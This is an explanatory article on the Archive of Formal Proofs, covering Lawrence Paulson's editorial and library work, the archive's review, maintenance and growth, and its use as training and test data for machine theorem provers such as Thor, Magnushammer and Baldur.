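# Lawrence Paulson on the Archive of Formal Proofs as a mathematical library and AI corpus

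## What the Archive of Formal Proofs is and what Paulson does for it

The Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) is an online collection of mathematics, logic and computer science in which Isabelle, a proof assistant, has checked every proof. People write proofs in Isabelle's formal language, and the program verifies each step. Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein created the archive in 2004, according to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a September 2025 talk by Manuel Eberl, one of the current editors. Anyone may submit work. An editor reviews each submission, and those accepted become entries, which the maintainers keep running as Isabelle changes.

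By 2026 the archive held more than a thousand entries by about six hundred authors. Lawrence Paulson of the University of Cambridge, who wrote the first version of Isabelle in 1986, is one of its authors and editors. Isabelle users treat the archive as a library, and machine learning researchers have trained and tested their systems on it.

### Isabelle and its two styles of proof

A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out whatever a trained reader can fill in, whereas a proof assistant accepts only gaps that its own procedures can close. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, trace Isabelle's way of enforcing this to LCF, a system that Robin Milner and others built at Edinburgh in the 1970s. A small core of the program, the kernel, contains the logic's rules of inference and is the only code that can create an object of the type "theorem". All the other code,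 including the procedures that search for proofs, has to go through it. A mistake in a search procedure can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. The kernel does not protect against a wrong definition. As Paulson and colleagues stress, no system can check whether a definition matches what its author had in mind, so somebody has to read it.

Isabelle supports several logics, but nearly all of the archive uses Isabelle/HOL, which is Isabelle with higher-order logic. Every expression in this logic has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from reals to reals", and statements can generalise over functions and sets as well as individual numbers. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) have more expressive logics. Isabelle's developers have focused on automation and speed instead.

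One of the two ways to write an Isabelle proof is as a tactic proof, a list of commands that each replace the current goal with simpler ones until none remain. The intermediate goals appear on the author's screen while the commands run, but they are not in the text. Paulson and colleagues compare reading such a proof to playing blindfold chess. Paulson's lecture *Machine Learning and the Formalisation Of Mathematics* (2020) included a tactic proof of the intermediate value theorem (a continuous function passes through every value between its values at two points). The commands filled a slide, and the next slide, headed "Where's the intuition?", had the familiar picture of a curve crossing a horizontal line.

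A structured proof in Isar, a language added to Isabelle in the late 1990s, states its intermediate claims explicitly. To show that "A and B" implies "B and A", the author writes the assumption "A and B" with a label, states the new goal "B and A", and then proves B and A separately, citing the label each time. Longer proofs nest such blocks inside one another. Paulson (2023), in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician*, prints a proof about the derivative of a polynomial with integer coefficients, in which a reader with a little training can see how shifting the index turns one sum into another. He concedes that checking program code often produces formulas a page long, which only tactics can handle. In his experience, though, most proofs that mathematicians write by hand are easy to express in Isar.

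Many steps in either style are obvious to a person but tedious to justify. Isabelle users can try to prove them with Sledgehammer, a tool that Paulson's group first developed at Cambridge and that Jasmin Blanchette and others later rewrote in Munich. When the user clicks to start it, Sledgehammer selects the facts most likely to help from the thousands available, translates them and the goal into the simpler logic of external automatic provers, and runs those provers in the background. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer keeps only the list of facts it used, typically no more than eight. Isabelle's own tactics then rebuild the proof from that list through the kernel, so the user does not have to trust the external prover. The user pastes the resulting line into the text.

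A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from a lot of text to produce plausible new text. Plausible mathematics is often wrong, but Paulson points out that when a model writes in Isabelle's language, Isabelle can check the result immediately.

### How an entry gets in and stays working

An author submits theory files, which hold the definitions, lemmas and proofs, together with a configuration file, the material for a PDF document, an abstract, and details such as names and topics. The mandatory style rules on the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* page forbid `sorry`, the command that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. The command is useful in drafts, and Paulson has suggested that mathematicians might formalise their definitions and main arguments while leaving the obvious claims under `sorry`. In the archive, however, every later entry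 that relied on such a claim would depend on something unproved.

Authors must also remove calls to Sledgehammer, so that the text contains the proof it found and not an instruction to search again. Other rules make later repairs easier. Proofs may not mention variable names that Isabelle generates, such as `xa`, and authors should add a comment to warn maintainers about any step that takes more than about a minute. The editors prefer structured proofs but do not insist on them. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues found that 48,755 of the 64,497 lemmas in the archive in April 2015 had proofs with no structured commands. Many of those proofs were presumably too short to need any.

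Before the editors receive a submission, a server builds it in an isolated sandbox, and a program called a linter flags poor style. One editor then claims the submission and almost always reviews it alone. Eberl says the editor checks that the entry accurately formalises what its author says it does (he calls this "honesty"), is not trivial, follows the style guidelines, and is well structured and explained. The requirements are low, and editors only sometimes reject an entry. The process takes between a few days and several weeks, often with some correspondence about formatting or fragile proof steps.

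This review is less thorough than the word "refereeing" suggests. Eberl admits that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee even honesty in his sense. Isabelle verifies that the theorems follow from the definitions, but the assurance that the definitions match the abstract depends largely on how closely one person read them. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page compares the archive's organisation to that of a scientific journal. Eberl compares the archive to a data repository, except that the archive's maintainers promise to keep every entry working.

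Keeping that promise takes continual work. An accepted entry goes online at once, and its author must agree to maintain it or nominate someone who will. Eberl thinks it unrealistic to expect every author to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely, and in practice whoever breaks an entry has to fix it, normally within a week or two. An editor, usually Klein, copies the new entry into the development version of the archive, where it often breaks because Isabelle has changed since the last release. From then on, nearly every change to the archive or to the distribution, meaning the core libraries that come with Isabelle, triggers a rebuild of all but the slowest entries. By 2024 a rebuild often took one to two hours on a powerful server. Fabian Huch and Makarius Wenzel then wrote a build manager that spreads the work over several machines, and with eight of them building the archive takes about 45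 minutes. Even with faster machines, a small change to the distribution can break many entries at once, which Eberl says may discourage people from improving the distribution.

Isabelle has a new release roughly every nine months. The *Plan for Isabelle2026 (October 2026)* (2025) schedules the first release candidate for 14 September 2026, a separate repository for the release from 28 September, and the final version for 19 October. In the weeks before a release, contributors make no big changes and get everything into working order. Klein releases the matching version of the archive a few days after Isabelle's release. Visitors to the main site see that fixed version while authors work on the next one, and older versions stay accessible.

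Authors should revise an entry monotonically, adding material without substantially altering what is there, because other entries may build on it. For any other major change, they have to submit a new entry and explain how it relates to the old one. This rule is a custom, and according to Eberl nobody checks or enforces it.

Smaller revisions are common. On a developers' mailing list in 2017, Nipkow estimated that roughly every second line of an entry changes over time, though he could not recall exactly what the underlying figure measured. In *AFP statistics*, Paulson (2017) replied that the developers could be proud of this. He had compared successive releases of other proof assistants and found their proofs "write-only", meaning that people added new ones and almost never changed the old. Work outside the archive can decay. Eberl's example is Jeremy Avigad's Isabelle proof of the prime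 number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. The proof never entered the archive and succumbed to bit rot.

### Paulson's part

Nipkow and Klein founded the archive, and Paulson's connection to it begins with Isabelle. He states in his curriculum vitae that he was the system's sole developer for years, and that Nipkow and his colleagues have taken an increasingly prominent role since 1990. Paulson became professor of computational logic at Cambridge in 2002 and has been emeritus since 2024. He is still one of the eight editors listed on the archive's main site. The *About* page for the development version lists ten, adding Mohammad Abdulaziz and Blanchette.

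Paulson has not written an unusually large share of the archive. In 2015, Blanchette and colleagues ranked contributors by lines and found that five people, not including Paulson, had written a third of it. All five had worked on programming languages, data structures and model checking (the automatic verification of systems). Most of the archive's entries, 146 of 215, were also classified under computer science.

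Paulson's later entries helped add modern mathematics to the Archive. Several came out of ALEXANDRIA, his 2017 to 2023 project on formal proof for working mathematicians. With Chelsea Edmonds and Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki, he formalised Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which says that the vertices of any large graph can be split into a bounded number of parts with evenly spread edges between almost all pairs of parts. They then used it to prove Roth's theorem, which says that any sufficiently dense set of natural numbers contains three evenly spaced members. Koutsoukou-Argyraki proposed the project in July 2021, and they finished both proofs by the end of December. The Archive of Formal Proofs front page also lists his entry on Fisher's inequality, with Edmonds, and a 2025 entry on elliptic functions, with Eberl, Anthony Bordg and Wenda Li.

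His least visible contribution is moving material from entries into the distribution. The distribution holds general-purpose theories, and only about fifteen active maintainers can change it. In Eberl's example, basic complex analysis belongs in the distribution, while the more specialised Riemann zeta function belongs in the archive. But nearly everyone who formalises a theorem finds some general fact missing from the library, proves it on the spot, and leaves it in a file with a name like `More_List` or under a comment that somebody should move it.

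If nobody moves a general lemma to a suitable place, the next author who needs it must either import an unrelated entry or prove it again. General results about polynomials in several variables, for example, are scattered over half a dozen entries that only use such polynomials and that import one another. Someone has to decide where each lemma belongs and move it there, but few people have the necessary access, and they tend to be busy. Eberl names Paulson as "the main person who regularly does this". This work does not appear in a list of entries and authors, but it makes the archive more of a library than the submission process alone would.

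The archive also depends heavily on one retired professor. Nipkow has retired too, and Eberl expects the Munich group, which runs the build servers, to dissolve soon. He suggests that a non-profit organisation take over the infrastructure, perhaps with money from companies that use Isabelle, but he had no settled plan in 2025. He hopes better refactoring tools will help with the backlog of misplaced lemmas, and the editors intend to ask authors to point out what should move.

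### Growth

Blanchette and colleagues measured the archive as it stood on 16 April 2015. Paulson gave round figures in his 2020 lecture and his 2023 paper, and Eberl gave newer ones in his talk. The latest figures come from the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* page. An older, undated copy of the page also survives under the same title.

| Date | Entries | Authors | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
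| April 2015 | 215 | 158 | 1,018,800 | Blanchette and colleagues |
| 2020 | not given | "hundreds" | nearly 2.6 million | Paulson |
| Undated | 709 | 430 | about 3,656,500 | Archive of Formal Proofs |
| 2023 | well over 700 | not given | nearly 4 million | Paulson |
| September 2025 | 929 | 566 | about 5.3 million | Eberl |
| 2026 | 1,024 | 607 | about 5,421,600 | Archive of Formal Proofs |

The line counts are not strictly comparable, because the 2015 figure includes comments and leaves out empty lines, while the later sources do not state their method. Paulson's figure for 2020 is for "proof lines", but he must have meant all the text. Proofs make up only about 60% of the archive, so 2.6 million lines of proof would imply a total of more than 4 million, which the archive had not reached even three years later. Makarius (2017) pointed out in *AFP statistics* that the website's growth chart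 assigned each entry's current size to the year the entry first appeared, so later additions made the early years look bigger.

The broad picture is still a fivefold increase in ten years, but the most recent figures show a change of pace. The dated list in the development version of the Archive of Formal Proofs has about 95 entries for 2026 up to mid-October, against 73 for all of 2025. The new entries are also short. Between Eberl's count and the latest one, the archive gained 95 entries but only some 120,000 lines, or about 1,300 lines per entry. In 2025 the average was around 6,000 and the median 3,200. Eberl's total is rounded, so the figure per entry is approximate, but rounding cannot explain a gap that wide. A team of three, Arthur Freitas Ramos, David Barros Hulak and Ruy de Queiroz, wrote more than thirty of the 2026 entries on the archive's front page.

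## Paulson's case for a shared library, and the objections

Paulson applied to the European Research Council for the ALEXANDRIA grant in 2016, when the archive had nearly 300 entries. He opened the proposal with a page from a textbook on the axiom of choice, whose footnotes list results that other mathematicians had contradicted, withdrawn or never published. Computers could check such work, but Paulson also wanted formal proofs to explain mathematics to other mathematicians, as ordinary proofs do, and most of them looked like computer code. His first research question was therefore how to organise libraries of formal mathematics "so that they communicate ideas".

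Others hoped to solve the problem of errors with a new logical foundation. The best known was Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who advocated a system called homotopy type theory. Paulson replied that standards of rigour had kept rising since Newton and that work on foundations would never end. He thought mathematicians should build a large library now and expect to move it to new foundations "not once but repeatedly".

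Paulson planned to arrange this library according to the Cambridge undergraduate syllabus, with references to the literature. He acknowledged that the existing material contained overlap and duplication. His 2023 report on the project describes a reorganised analysis library and a long list of research-level theorems, but no library arranged by syllabus. The team mostly added individual entries to the archive, as other contributors do.

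### What ALEXANDRIA put into the archive

The turn towards research mathematics was partly due to Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who had started using Lean. Buzzard complained that people had formalised long proofs about simple objects, much of it 19th-century mathematics, and that nobody had even defined a Grothendieck scheme, a basic object of modern algebraic geometry. He and his colleagues then defined schemes in Lean. According to Paulson, Buzzard also claimed that Isabelle's type system was too simple to define them.

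Schemes are difficult to formalise because a scheme attaches a ring (a system with addition and multiplication) to every open region of a space. Lean has dependent types, which can vary with a value, so the type of the ring for a region U can depend on U. Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types, so Bordg, Paulson and Li used sets instead. They organised the layers of definitions with locales, which are named packages of assumptions that an author can reopen at any point. Paulson (2021) wrote in *ALEXANDRIA* that the result refuted the claim that Isabelle's logic cannot handle real-world mathematics.

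It refutes the claim that Isabelle cannot express schemes, but does not settle whether expressing them there is convenient. In *Growing Mathlib*, an account of Lean's main library by people who maintain it, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) credit dependent types with making objects such as schemes more natural to express. Paulson replies that dependent types cause problems of their own. In Lean, a proof that i = j does not make the types T(i) and T(j) the same, and he reports that the first Lean definition of schemes had to be abandoned for this reason.

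Formalising Szemerédi's regularity lemma tested the mathematical literature more than the logic. Edmonds, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson found that their sources confused "subset" with "proper subset" and mixed up several versions of the lemma, and that one minor claim was false. They realised how much these errors mattered only when they tried to use the lemma to prove Roth's theorem. A group in the Cambridge mathematics department formalised a slightly different version in Lean at about the same time, so neither Isabelle nor Lean had an obvious advantage here.

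In *The End (?) of the ALEXANDRIA project*, written on the project's last day in August 2023, Paulson counted 33 entries that the archive had accepted from the team, on topics including additive combinatorics, block designs and infinite versions of Ramsey's theorem. He concluded that formalising even advanced mathematics is "largely a matter of perseverance" and that dependent types are unnecessary. He also wrote that full formalisation was still not really practical, and that Lean's users had made astonishing progress over the same years.

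### Three reasons for structured proofs

In his 2020 lecture, Paulson argued that formal proofs should be structured so that people can understand, reuse and repair them, or translate them to other systems.

Being able to understand a proof matters most to someone who does not trust the software. Paulson (2018), in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, pictured a sceptical mathematician who learns that Isabelle defines x/0 as 0. The sceptic could inspect a readable proof directly. Verifying the proof assistant with another program would not help, because the sceptic would then have to trust that program. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, Paulson predicted that only human-oriented proofs would attract mathematicians. Lean's popularity counts against that prediction, because many mathematicians have adopted it even though its users write mostly tactic proofs.

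The argument about repair is that structured proofs are easier to fix when the library changes. If a change invalidates one step of a structured proof, the surrounding text still states what that step was supposed to establish, and Sledgehammer can often find a new justification. In a tactic proof, one altered result can break every command after it. In *Porting HOL Light’s Multivariate Analysis Library*, Paulson (2017) argued that authors in other systems protect their proofs by spelling out trivial steps and avoiding powerful automation, whose behaviour changes between versions. On one slide, he asked the audience to find the idea in a block of commands. The idea was the formula cos z = (e^{iz} + e^{−iz})/2, and every other step was trivial.

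Fear of breaking things would also explain why Paulson found proofs in other systems "write-only" that same year. He did not name the systems, and the description does not fit Mathlib today. Baanen and colleagues call generalisations and reorganisations "exceedingly common" there. In one such change, Yuyang Zhao split combined notions such as "ordered commutative monoid" into an algebraic part and an ordering part, which made the whole library compile 6% faster. Mathlib's maintainers control fragility with linters. One warns authors when they run a general simplifier and then a command that works only if the simplifier's output has an exact form.

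The archive does not show how much structure helps with repair, since its maintainers have kept its many unstructured proofs working too. Structure probably matters most in long proofs, because a short one is easy to redo in any style. But both communities also rebuild everything after each change, which may help keep proofs working as much as structure does.

### Moving mathematics between systems

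Paulson's evidence about translation comes from years of doing it by hand. HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant, uses nearly the same logic as Isabelle/HOL and has a very large analysis library, which had 289,000 lines in 2017. By then Paulson had ported about 50,000 of them. Automatic proof translators already existed, but they replay the tiny logical inferences of one system inside another. This produces verified theorems without readable proofs, and he observed that people seldom used the results.

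His own method started with a script that converted a theorem's statement into Isabelle's notation. He then searched the HOL Light commands for clues to the argument, wrote down the intermediate claims he could guess, and left Isabelle's automation to fill the gaps. If that failed, he went back to the source, looked for ideas online or formalised a different proof.

One example concerns stereographic projection, which flattens a sphere with one point missing onto a plane. The theorem generalises this to the boundary of any bounded convex set S. Harrison's proof is 51 lines of commands that Paulson calls unintelligible. In the Isabelle version a reader can see the plan:

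1. Choose a flat set U with the same dimension as S, and a point z in it.
2. Match the boundary of S continuously with the part of a sphere around z that lies in U.
3. Remove one point from each side.
4. Apply the result already proved for spheres.

Porting also exposed a weakness in Isabelle's own library. HOL Light's types cannot contain a number n, so Harrison represented n-dimensional space using a type that has exactly n elements. Isabelle has type classes, which let an author prove a theorem once for every type that satisfies certain laws. Paulson at first presented this as a gain in generality, but by 2021 he was calling much of that generality illusory, because the theorems applied only to spaces that are whole types, which excluded many interesting spaces.

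He went back to HOL Light for a more general treatment. Paulson (2023), in *Porting the HOL Light metric space library*, describes a first batch of 1,335 lemmas about spaces that consist of any set with a distance function, which took up more than 24,000 lines. He then linked this version to the old one so that Isabelle could simplify general statements to the older ones where both applied. The library now has two treatments of metric spaces, and Paulson accepts that Isabelle's simple types may force authors to duplicate some proofs.

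Paulson admitted that when translating proofs, "half the time I had no idea what the actual argument was". The admission is awkward because he had told an audience that "Proofs should communicate ideas!" It also suggests that a translator needs the main intermediate claims and strong automation, but does not need to understand the argument. He argued similarly in 2018 that if the original proofs are structured, a program could translate them from the text alone, even after the old system has disappeared.

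Paulson's ports do not test the larger prediction that mathematics will move to quite different foundations, because HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL have the same foundations. The ports also did not require the original proofs to be structured. Lean's users have since carried out a bigger move, from Lean 3 to the incompatible Lean 4. A program by Mario Carneiro produced a rough translation, and volunteers repaired about a million lines in ten months. They left more than 5,000 notes marking awkward workarounds, about 1,500 of which remained in 2025. Lean 3 and Lean 4 are also closely related, but the move shows that a community can migrate a large library of tactic proofs if enough people take part.

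### The case for a single library

Paulson's proposal contains a good argument for a more unified library than the archive. He pointed out that Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers but its proof needs elliptic curves and modular forms, and that today's mathematicians must be able to draw on any field. If two archive entries define the same kind of object differently, anyone who wants to combine their theorems must first connect the definitions. Mathlib's reviewers try to prevent this by asking how each contribution fits into the rest of the library before they accept it.

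Baanen and colleagues argue that this integration makes Mathlib well suited to current research. Their examples include Lean proofs of a result by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen in condensed mathematics and of a recent breakthrough by Timothy Gowers, Terence Tao and others in additive combinatorics. Mathlib requires review even though Lean has already checked the proofs, because a correct theorem can still be stated in a form that is hard for others to use. Newcomers also learn from review how to design definitions.

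The drawback is that proposed changes to Mathlib wait in a queue. In 2025 it had about 1,500 open proposals and around 30 maintainers, most of whom also had teaching or administrative duties. An author submitting to the archive deals with one editor and usually gets an answer within weeks.

The archive's weakness is that its entries build little on one another. Eberl reports that most are not used by any other entry. This is limited evidence, since many entries verify one particular algorithm and have no reason to be a foundation for anything else. The scattered material on polynomials in several variables is stronger evidence, because several authors needed it and nobody has put it in one place. Eberl thinks this is because the situation is "not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess". In Mathlib, a reviewer could have asked for the clean-up before accepting the second or third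 contribution.

Isabelle's distribution does serve as an integrated library, however. Its maintainers moved the theory of "big O" notation into it from the archive, and moved Bernoulli numbers from the distribution to the archive. Some archive entries also serve as shared foundations. Paulson's *Set theory with types* (2025) describes one, `ZFC_in_HOL`, which adds the full universe of standard set theory to Isabelle/HOL. Rebuilding the real numbers inside that universe would be tedious, so the entry uses type classes to embed existing Isabelle types in it. Authors can then combine results about infinite ordinals with ordinary analysis, and leave out the extra axioms when they don't need them.

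### Size, and what changed in 2026

In September 2025 Eberl called the archive arguably the largest centralised repository of formal proofs, two to three times the size of Mathlib, but said Lean was catching up fast. Isabelle users had formalised 92 of the 100 theorems on a well-known list, compared with 82 for Lean.

Baanen and colleagues object that about half of the archive's articles analyse or verify algorithms. If those articles are of average length, the other articles contain about 2.4 million of the 4.8 million lines they counted, not far above Mathlib's 1.9 million. By this count, Mizar, a Polish system from the 1970s that inspired Isabelle's structured proofs, arguably has the larger library of mathematics.

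Two Lean projects changed the comparison in 2026. *FormaTheoria* (2026) is a single development of more than 994,000 lines that works towards the classification of finite simple groups. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) presents a collection of 211 separate Lean projects that AI agents gather and maintain.

| Collection | Lines | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs | about 5.42 million | 2026 | the archive's statistics |
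| Isabelle distribution | about 0.9 million | 2025 | Eberl |
| Mizar's library | 3.7 million | 2025 | Baanen and colleagues |
| Mathlib | 1.9 million | 2025 | Baanen and colleagues |
| Lean Pool | 3.23 million | 2026 | Ilin |

Mathlib (as of 2025) and Lean Pool together contain about 5.1 million lines, so the archive has lost most of its lead over Lean's maintained collections. Line counts are a crude measure, especially now that AI writes so many of them. AI alone wrote the proofs in 102 of Lean Pool's projects.

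Like the archive, Lean Pool keeps independent projects under their authors' names and updates them all together. Ilin started it partly because strict human review limits Mathlib to linear growth. Upkeep takes a lot of work, and one Lean update stopped 97 of 191 projects from compiling until agents and maintainers repaired them. Lean's users now have both an integrated library and an archive. Isabelle's users have had roughly the same arrangement since 2004, although the Isabelle distribution is less than half the size of Mathlib.

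### Journal or repository

The Archive of Formal Proofs website compares the archive to a scientific journal. The comparison is partly justified, since DBLP, the main bibliography of computer science, has indexed the archive since 2012. But Eberl, who prefers to call it a data repository, points out that the editors do not require novelty and do not promise that an author chose a good approach. Entries can also change after publication, which caused a problem when the editors tried to give them DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals attach to articles, because DOIs are meant for documents that never change.

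Readers can more safely rely on Eberl's description, because the editors cannot guarantee that an entry formalises its stated subject. Structured proofs do not solve this problem, since a clear proof can still be about the wrong object.

Using a theorem in another proof is a further check on it, as the team found when it applied the regularity lemma to Roth's theorem. Most archive entries have not been tested this way, because no other entry uses them. Journal referees have also reviewed the work behind some entries. For example, the work on schemes appeared in *Experimental Mathematics*, and the work on the regularity lemma in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*. Someone who wants to build on an entry that has had neither check should read its definitions first.

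### Who will pay

The archive needs servers and people to keep every entry working, as it promises to do, whereas a data repository can survive on cheap storage. ALEXANDRIA's grant ended in 2023. Paulson and Nipkow have retired, and Nipkow's group in Munich is due to close. That leaves much of the engineering dependent on Makarius Wenzel, who according to Eberl has no institutional resources. Lean is better placed because a non-profit, the Lean FRO, develops it and employs some of Mathlib's maintainers.

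Eberl suggests a similar body for Isabelle, which would need donors, and he mentions private Isabelle projects at Apple and Amazon Web Services. In 2025 he was optimistic, but he considered the organisational problems more daunting than the technical ones.

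## The archive as training data and test set for machine provers

Paulson wanted ALEXANDRIA to make the archive's proofs useful as examples. On an early project poster, he wrote that the archive, then 2 million lines long, contained common patterns of reasoning, which he called "proof idioms". Software would learn to recognise them and suggest them to someone writing a new proof. In 2023 Paulson admitted that he had proposed this "with no idea how" to do it.

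By 2020 Paulson thought machine learning might be the way to automate proofs. In a lecture that year, he argued that the archive was good training data because it had millions of lines by hundreds of authors with different styles, and because its structured proofs include explicit intermediate claims. He gave examples of proof idioms from analysis. Authors often bound a quantity with a chain of inequalities, usually by the triangle inequality, and the libraries had hundreds of such chains. They also find a small ball around a point in an open set, or shift the index of a sum and drop a term that equals zero. He called one proof about sums painful even though its steps were routine, and asked whether a program could learn some of those steps from similar proofs.

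Earlier systems such as TacticToe predicted the next tactic. Paulson thought structured proofs needed a different approach, because they consist mostly of formulas, and a program has to write new formulas to continue such a proof.

The long, readable arguments that Paulson had in mind are a small share of the archive. Many of its proofs are unstructured. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 93% of proofs in the 2025 archive state at most five intermediate claims.

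The project's first tool for using the whole archive was a search engine, SErAPIS. Yiannos Stathopoulos, who joined in May 2019, built it with Koutsoukou-Argyraki. It searches the archive and the distribution by keyword or by abstract mathematical concept. The team also began the Isabelle Parallel Corpus, which pairs Isabelle theorems and proofs with the same mathematics in ordinary language. Such pairs are useful for autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Paulson expects autoformalisation to be easier with structured proofs, because the formal proof can follow the outline of the original.

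### From a proof to training examples

To learn from a theory file, a model needs examples that each consist of a question and an answer. Researchers usually make them by replaying the file in Isabelle:

1. Isabelle reads a theorem's statement and produces a proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the facts established so far.
2. A program records this state as the question and the author's next command as the answer.
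3. Isabelle runs the command, which changes the state, and the program records the next pair. This continues until the proof is finished.
4. The researchers set some theorems aside for testing and train the model on the others to produce the command when given the state.

Albert Jiang, Wenda Li, Jesse Michael Han and Yuhuai Wu built PISA, an interface between Isabelle and learning systems, in 2021. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 2.49 million examples from the archive and Isabelle's core library. The average proof state was 369 characters long and the average command 33.

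*IsarStep* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which Paulson co-authored, trained models to supply claims instead of proof commands. It hid one intermediate claim in a structured proof, and the model had to fill it in from the claims around it.

The derivative lemma that Paulson printed in his 2023 paper shows what this involves. It concerns the polynomial with terms cᵢxⁱ for i from 0 to n. When n is greater than 0, the proof has to connect two expressions for the derivative:

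- **Start:** the sum of i·cᵢ·x^(i−1) for i from 0 to n
- **End:** the sum of (i+1)·c₍ᵢ₊₁₎·xⁱ for i from 0 to n−1

The proof's first claim is that the starting sum equals the sum of ((i−1)+1)·cᵢ·x^(i−1) for i from 1 to n. Suppose we hide this claim. The model gets the assumption that n is greater than 0, the later steps and the conclusion that the starting sum equals the final sum. To recover the claim, it has to drop the term for i = 0, which is zero, and write i as (i−1)+1. Using i−1 as the new index then gives the final sum. This is one of the idioms from Paulson's lecture. The task can also include the library lemmas used to prove the hidden claim, such as the one that splits off the first term of a sum.

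The team mined 204,000 lemmas, 143,000 of them from the archive, and produced 820,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Their best model was a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, modified to process each claim separately before relating the claims to one another. Its first answer matched the hidden claim exactly in 22.8% of cases without the lemmas and 24.3% with them. An ordinary transformer reached 20.4% without the lemmas.

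Exact matching is too strict because it rejects correct alternatives, such as i instead of (i−1)+1 in the example above. The team used automatic provers to check whether other answers also led from the earlier claims to the later one, which added about five percentage points. The practical benefit was still small. In about 3,000 test cases the provers could not prove the later claim from the earlier ones unaided, and the model's suggestion enabled them to do so in only 61.

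In one experiment, accuracy at predicting a hidden claim in a proof fell from 22.8% to 14.6% when the team removed the labels showing how the surrounding claims related to it. This supports Paulson's view that a proof's structure is useful data. *LIME* (2021) reused the task to compare pretraining methods, but the best-known later provers generated commands or whole proofs instead.

### Provers trained on the archive

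LISA, which Jiang, Li, Han and Wu built alongside PISA, wrote proofs one command at a time. Isabelle ran each suggested command and returned the new state, from which the search continued. LISA's main difficulty was choosing facts, because the archive had more than 200,000 theorems, far too many to fit into a model's input. With a larger model of the same kind, Jiang and colleagues found that 28.2% of the commands that used no library facts advanced the proof, compared with 1.9% of those that used them.

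Their solution, Thor, left the choice of facts to Sledgehammer. In the training examples, wherever Sledgehammer could prove the current goal, the team replaced the original command with a marker that meant "call Sledgehammer". The model learned when to call Sledgehammer and wrote the other commands itself. Working separately, the model proved 39.0% of the test theorems, Sledgehammer proved 25.7%, and at least one of the two succeeded on 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, so some theorems needed both within a single proof.

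A team centred on Warsaw, again including Jiang, then tried to choose facts better than Sledgehammer does. In *Magnushammer*, Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) collected 4.4 million pairs, each consisting of a proof state and a fact that helped there. Of these, 1.1 million came from human proofs and the rest from running Sledgehammer on the same states. Magnushammer quickly picks 1,024 facts from the tens of thousands available, ranks them more carefully, and passes the best to Isabelle's tactics. It needed only 4,000 training examples to outperform Sledgehammer. The team also used it in Thor in place of Sledgehammer.

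Baldur, developed at the University of Massachusetts, the University of Illinois and Google, generates a whole proof at once. The team joined each theorem's commands back together and discarded the proof states, which made up most of the text (First and Ringer 2023). They argued that Isabelle proofs, unlike typical Coq proofs, are designed for people to read without seeing the states. Paulson makes a similar argument for structured proofs, but the team applied it to text processed by a model.

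One example in the Baldur paper comes from the archive's entry on polynomials. The lemma says that an additive function can be moved inside a sum. The original proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite case. Baldur found a two-line proof using an induction rule that covers both cases. Sledgehammer cannot prove the lemma by default because the proof needs induction. When Baldur's proof fails, a second model can use Isabelle's error message to try again, which raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points.

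In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu, Jiang, Li and colleagues had a language model translate competition problems from ordinary mathematical language into Isabelle. It translated 25.3% of them perfectly. Further training on the translated problems raised Thor's score from 29.9% to 35.2% on miniF2F, a test set of high-school competition problems.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), on which Jiang and Li also worked, begins with an informal proof by a person or a model. A language model turns it into a structured Isabelle proof with the justifications missing, and automatic provers try to fill them in. The language model works from a few examples in its prompt, so the team did not need to train it on the archive. The method solved 39.3% of the miniF2F test problems. It depends on Isar letting an author state the steps of an argument first and justify them later,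 a feature Paulson values.

Paulson co-wrote only one of these papers, *IsarStep*. But Jiang was a student in his group, Li was a postdoctoral researcher on ALEXANDRIA, and Paulson lists Thor and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* as work by the project's extended team.

In 2025 Xu and colleagues, a team led from Singapore, designed a proof language called Minilang for training data and translated about 85% of some 340,000 Isabelle proofs into it. They noted that Isar has many ways to write the same proof, including eleven constructs for passing facts to a step, and that a model has to learn from limited data that these are equivalent. Minilang has ten core operations. Each goal in a Minilang proof ends with a call to an improved Sledgehammer, and the model can suggest which facts Sledgehammer should use.

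The table shows the share of PISA test theorems that each system proved. The teams used different samples of 1,000 to 6,336 theorems, so differences of a few points mean little.

| System | Year | Led from | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 2021 | Cambridge | 33.2% |
| Thor | 2022 | Cambridge | 57.0% |
| Magnushammer, in one step | 2023 | Warsaw | 59.5% |
| Thor with Magnushammer | 2023 | Warsaw | 71.0% |
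| Baldur | 2023 | Massachusetts | 47.9% |
| Baldur or Thor | 2023 | Massachusetts | 65.7% |
| Minilang, first attempt | 2025 | Singapore | 69.1% |
| Minilang, best of eight attempts | 2025 | Singapore | 79.2% |

### General-purpose models in 2026

Newer systems use general-purpose language models without first training them on the archive. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou 2026) describes Isabellm, which runs on a laptop and can use various models. One part searches for a proof command by command, and another writes a structured outline and tries to fill the gaps. To help with the outline, Hou mined the archive for links between the words in a goal and the lemmas that authors used to prove such goals. The program suggests those lemmas to the model. This is a simple version of what Paulson had proposed ten years earlier.

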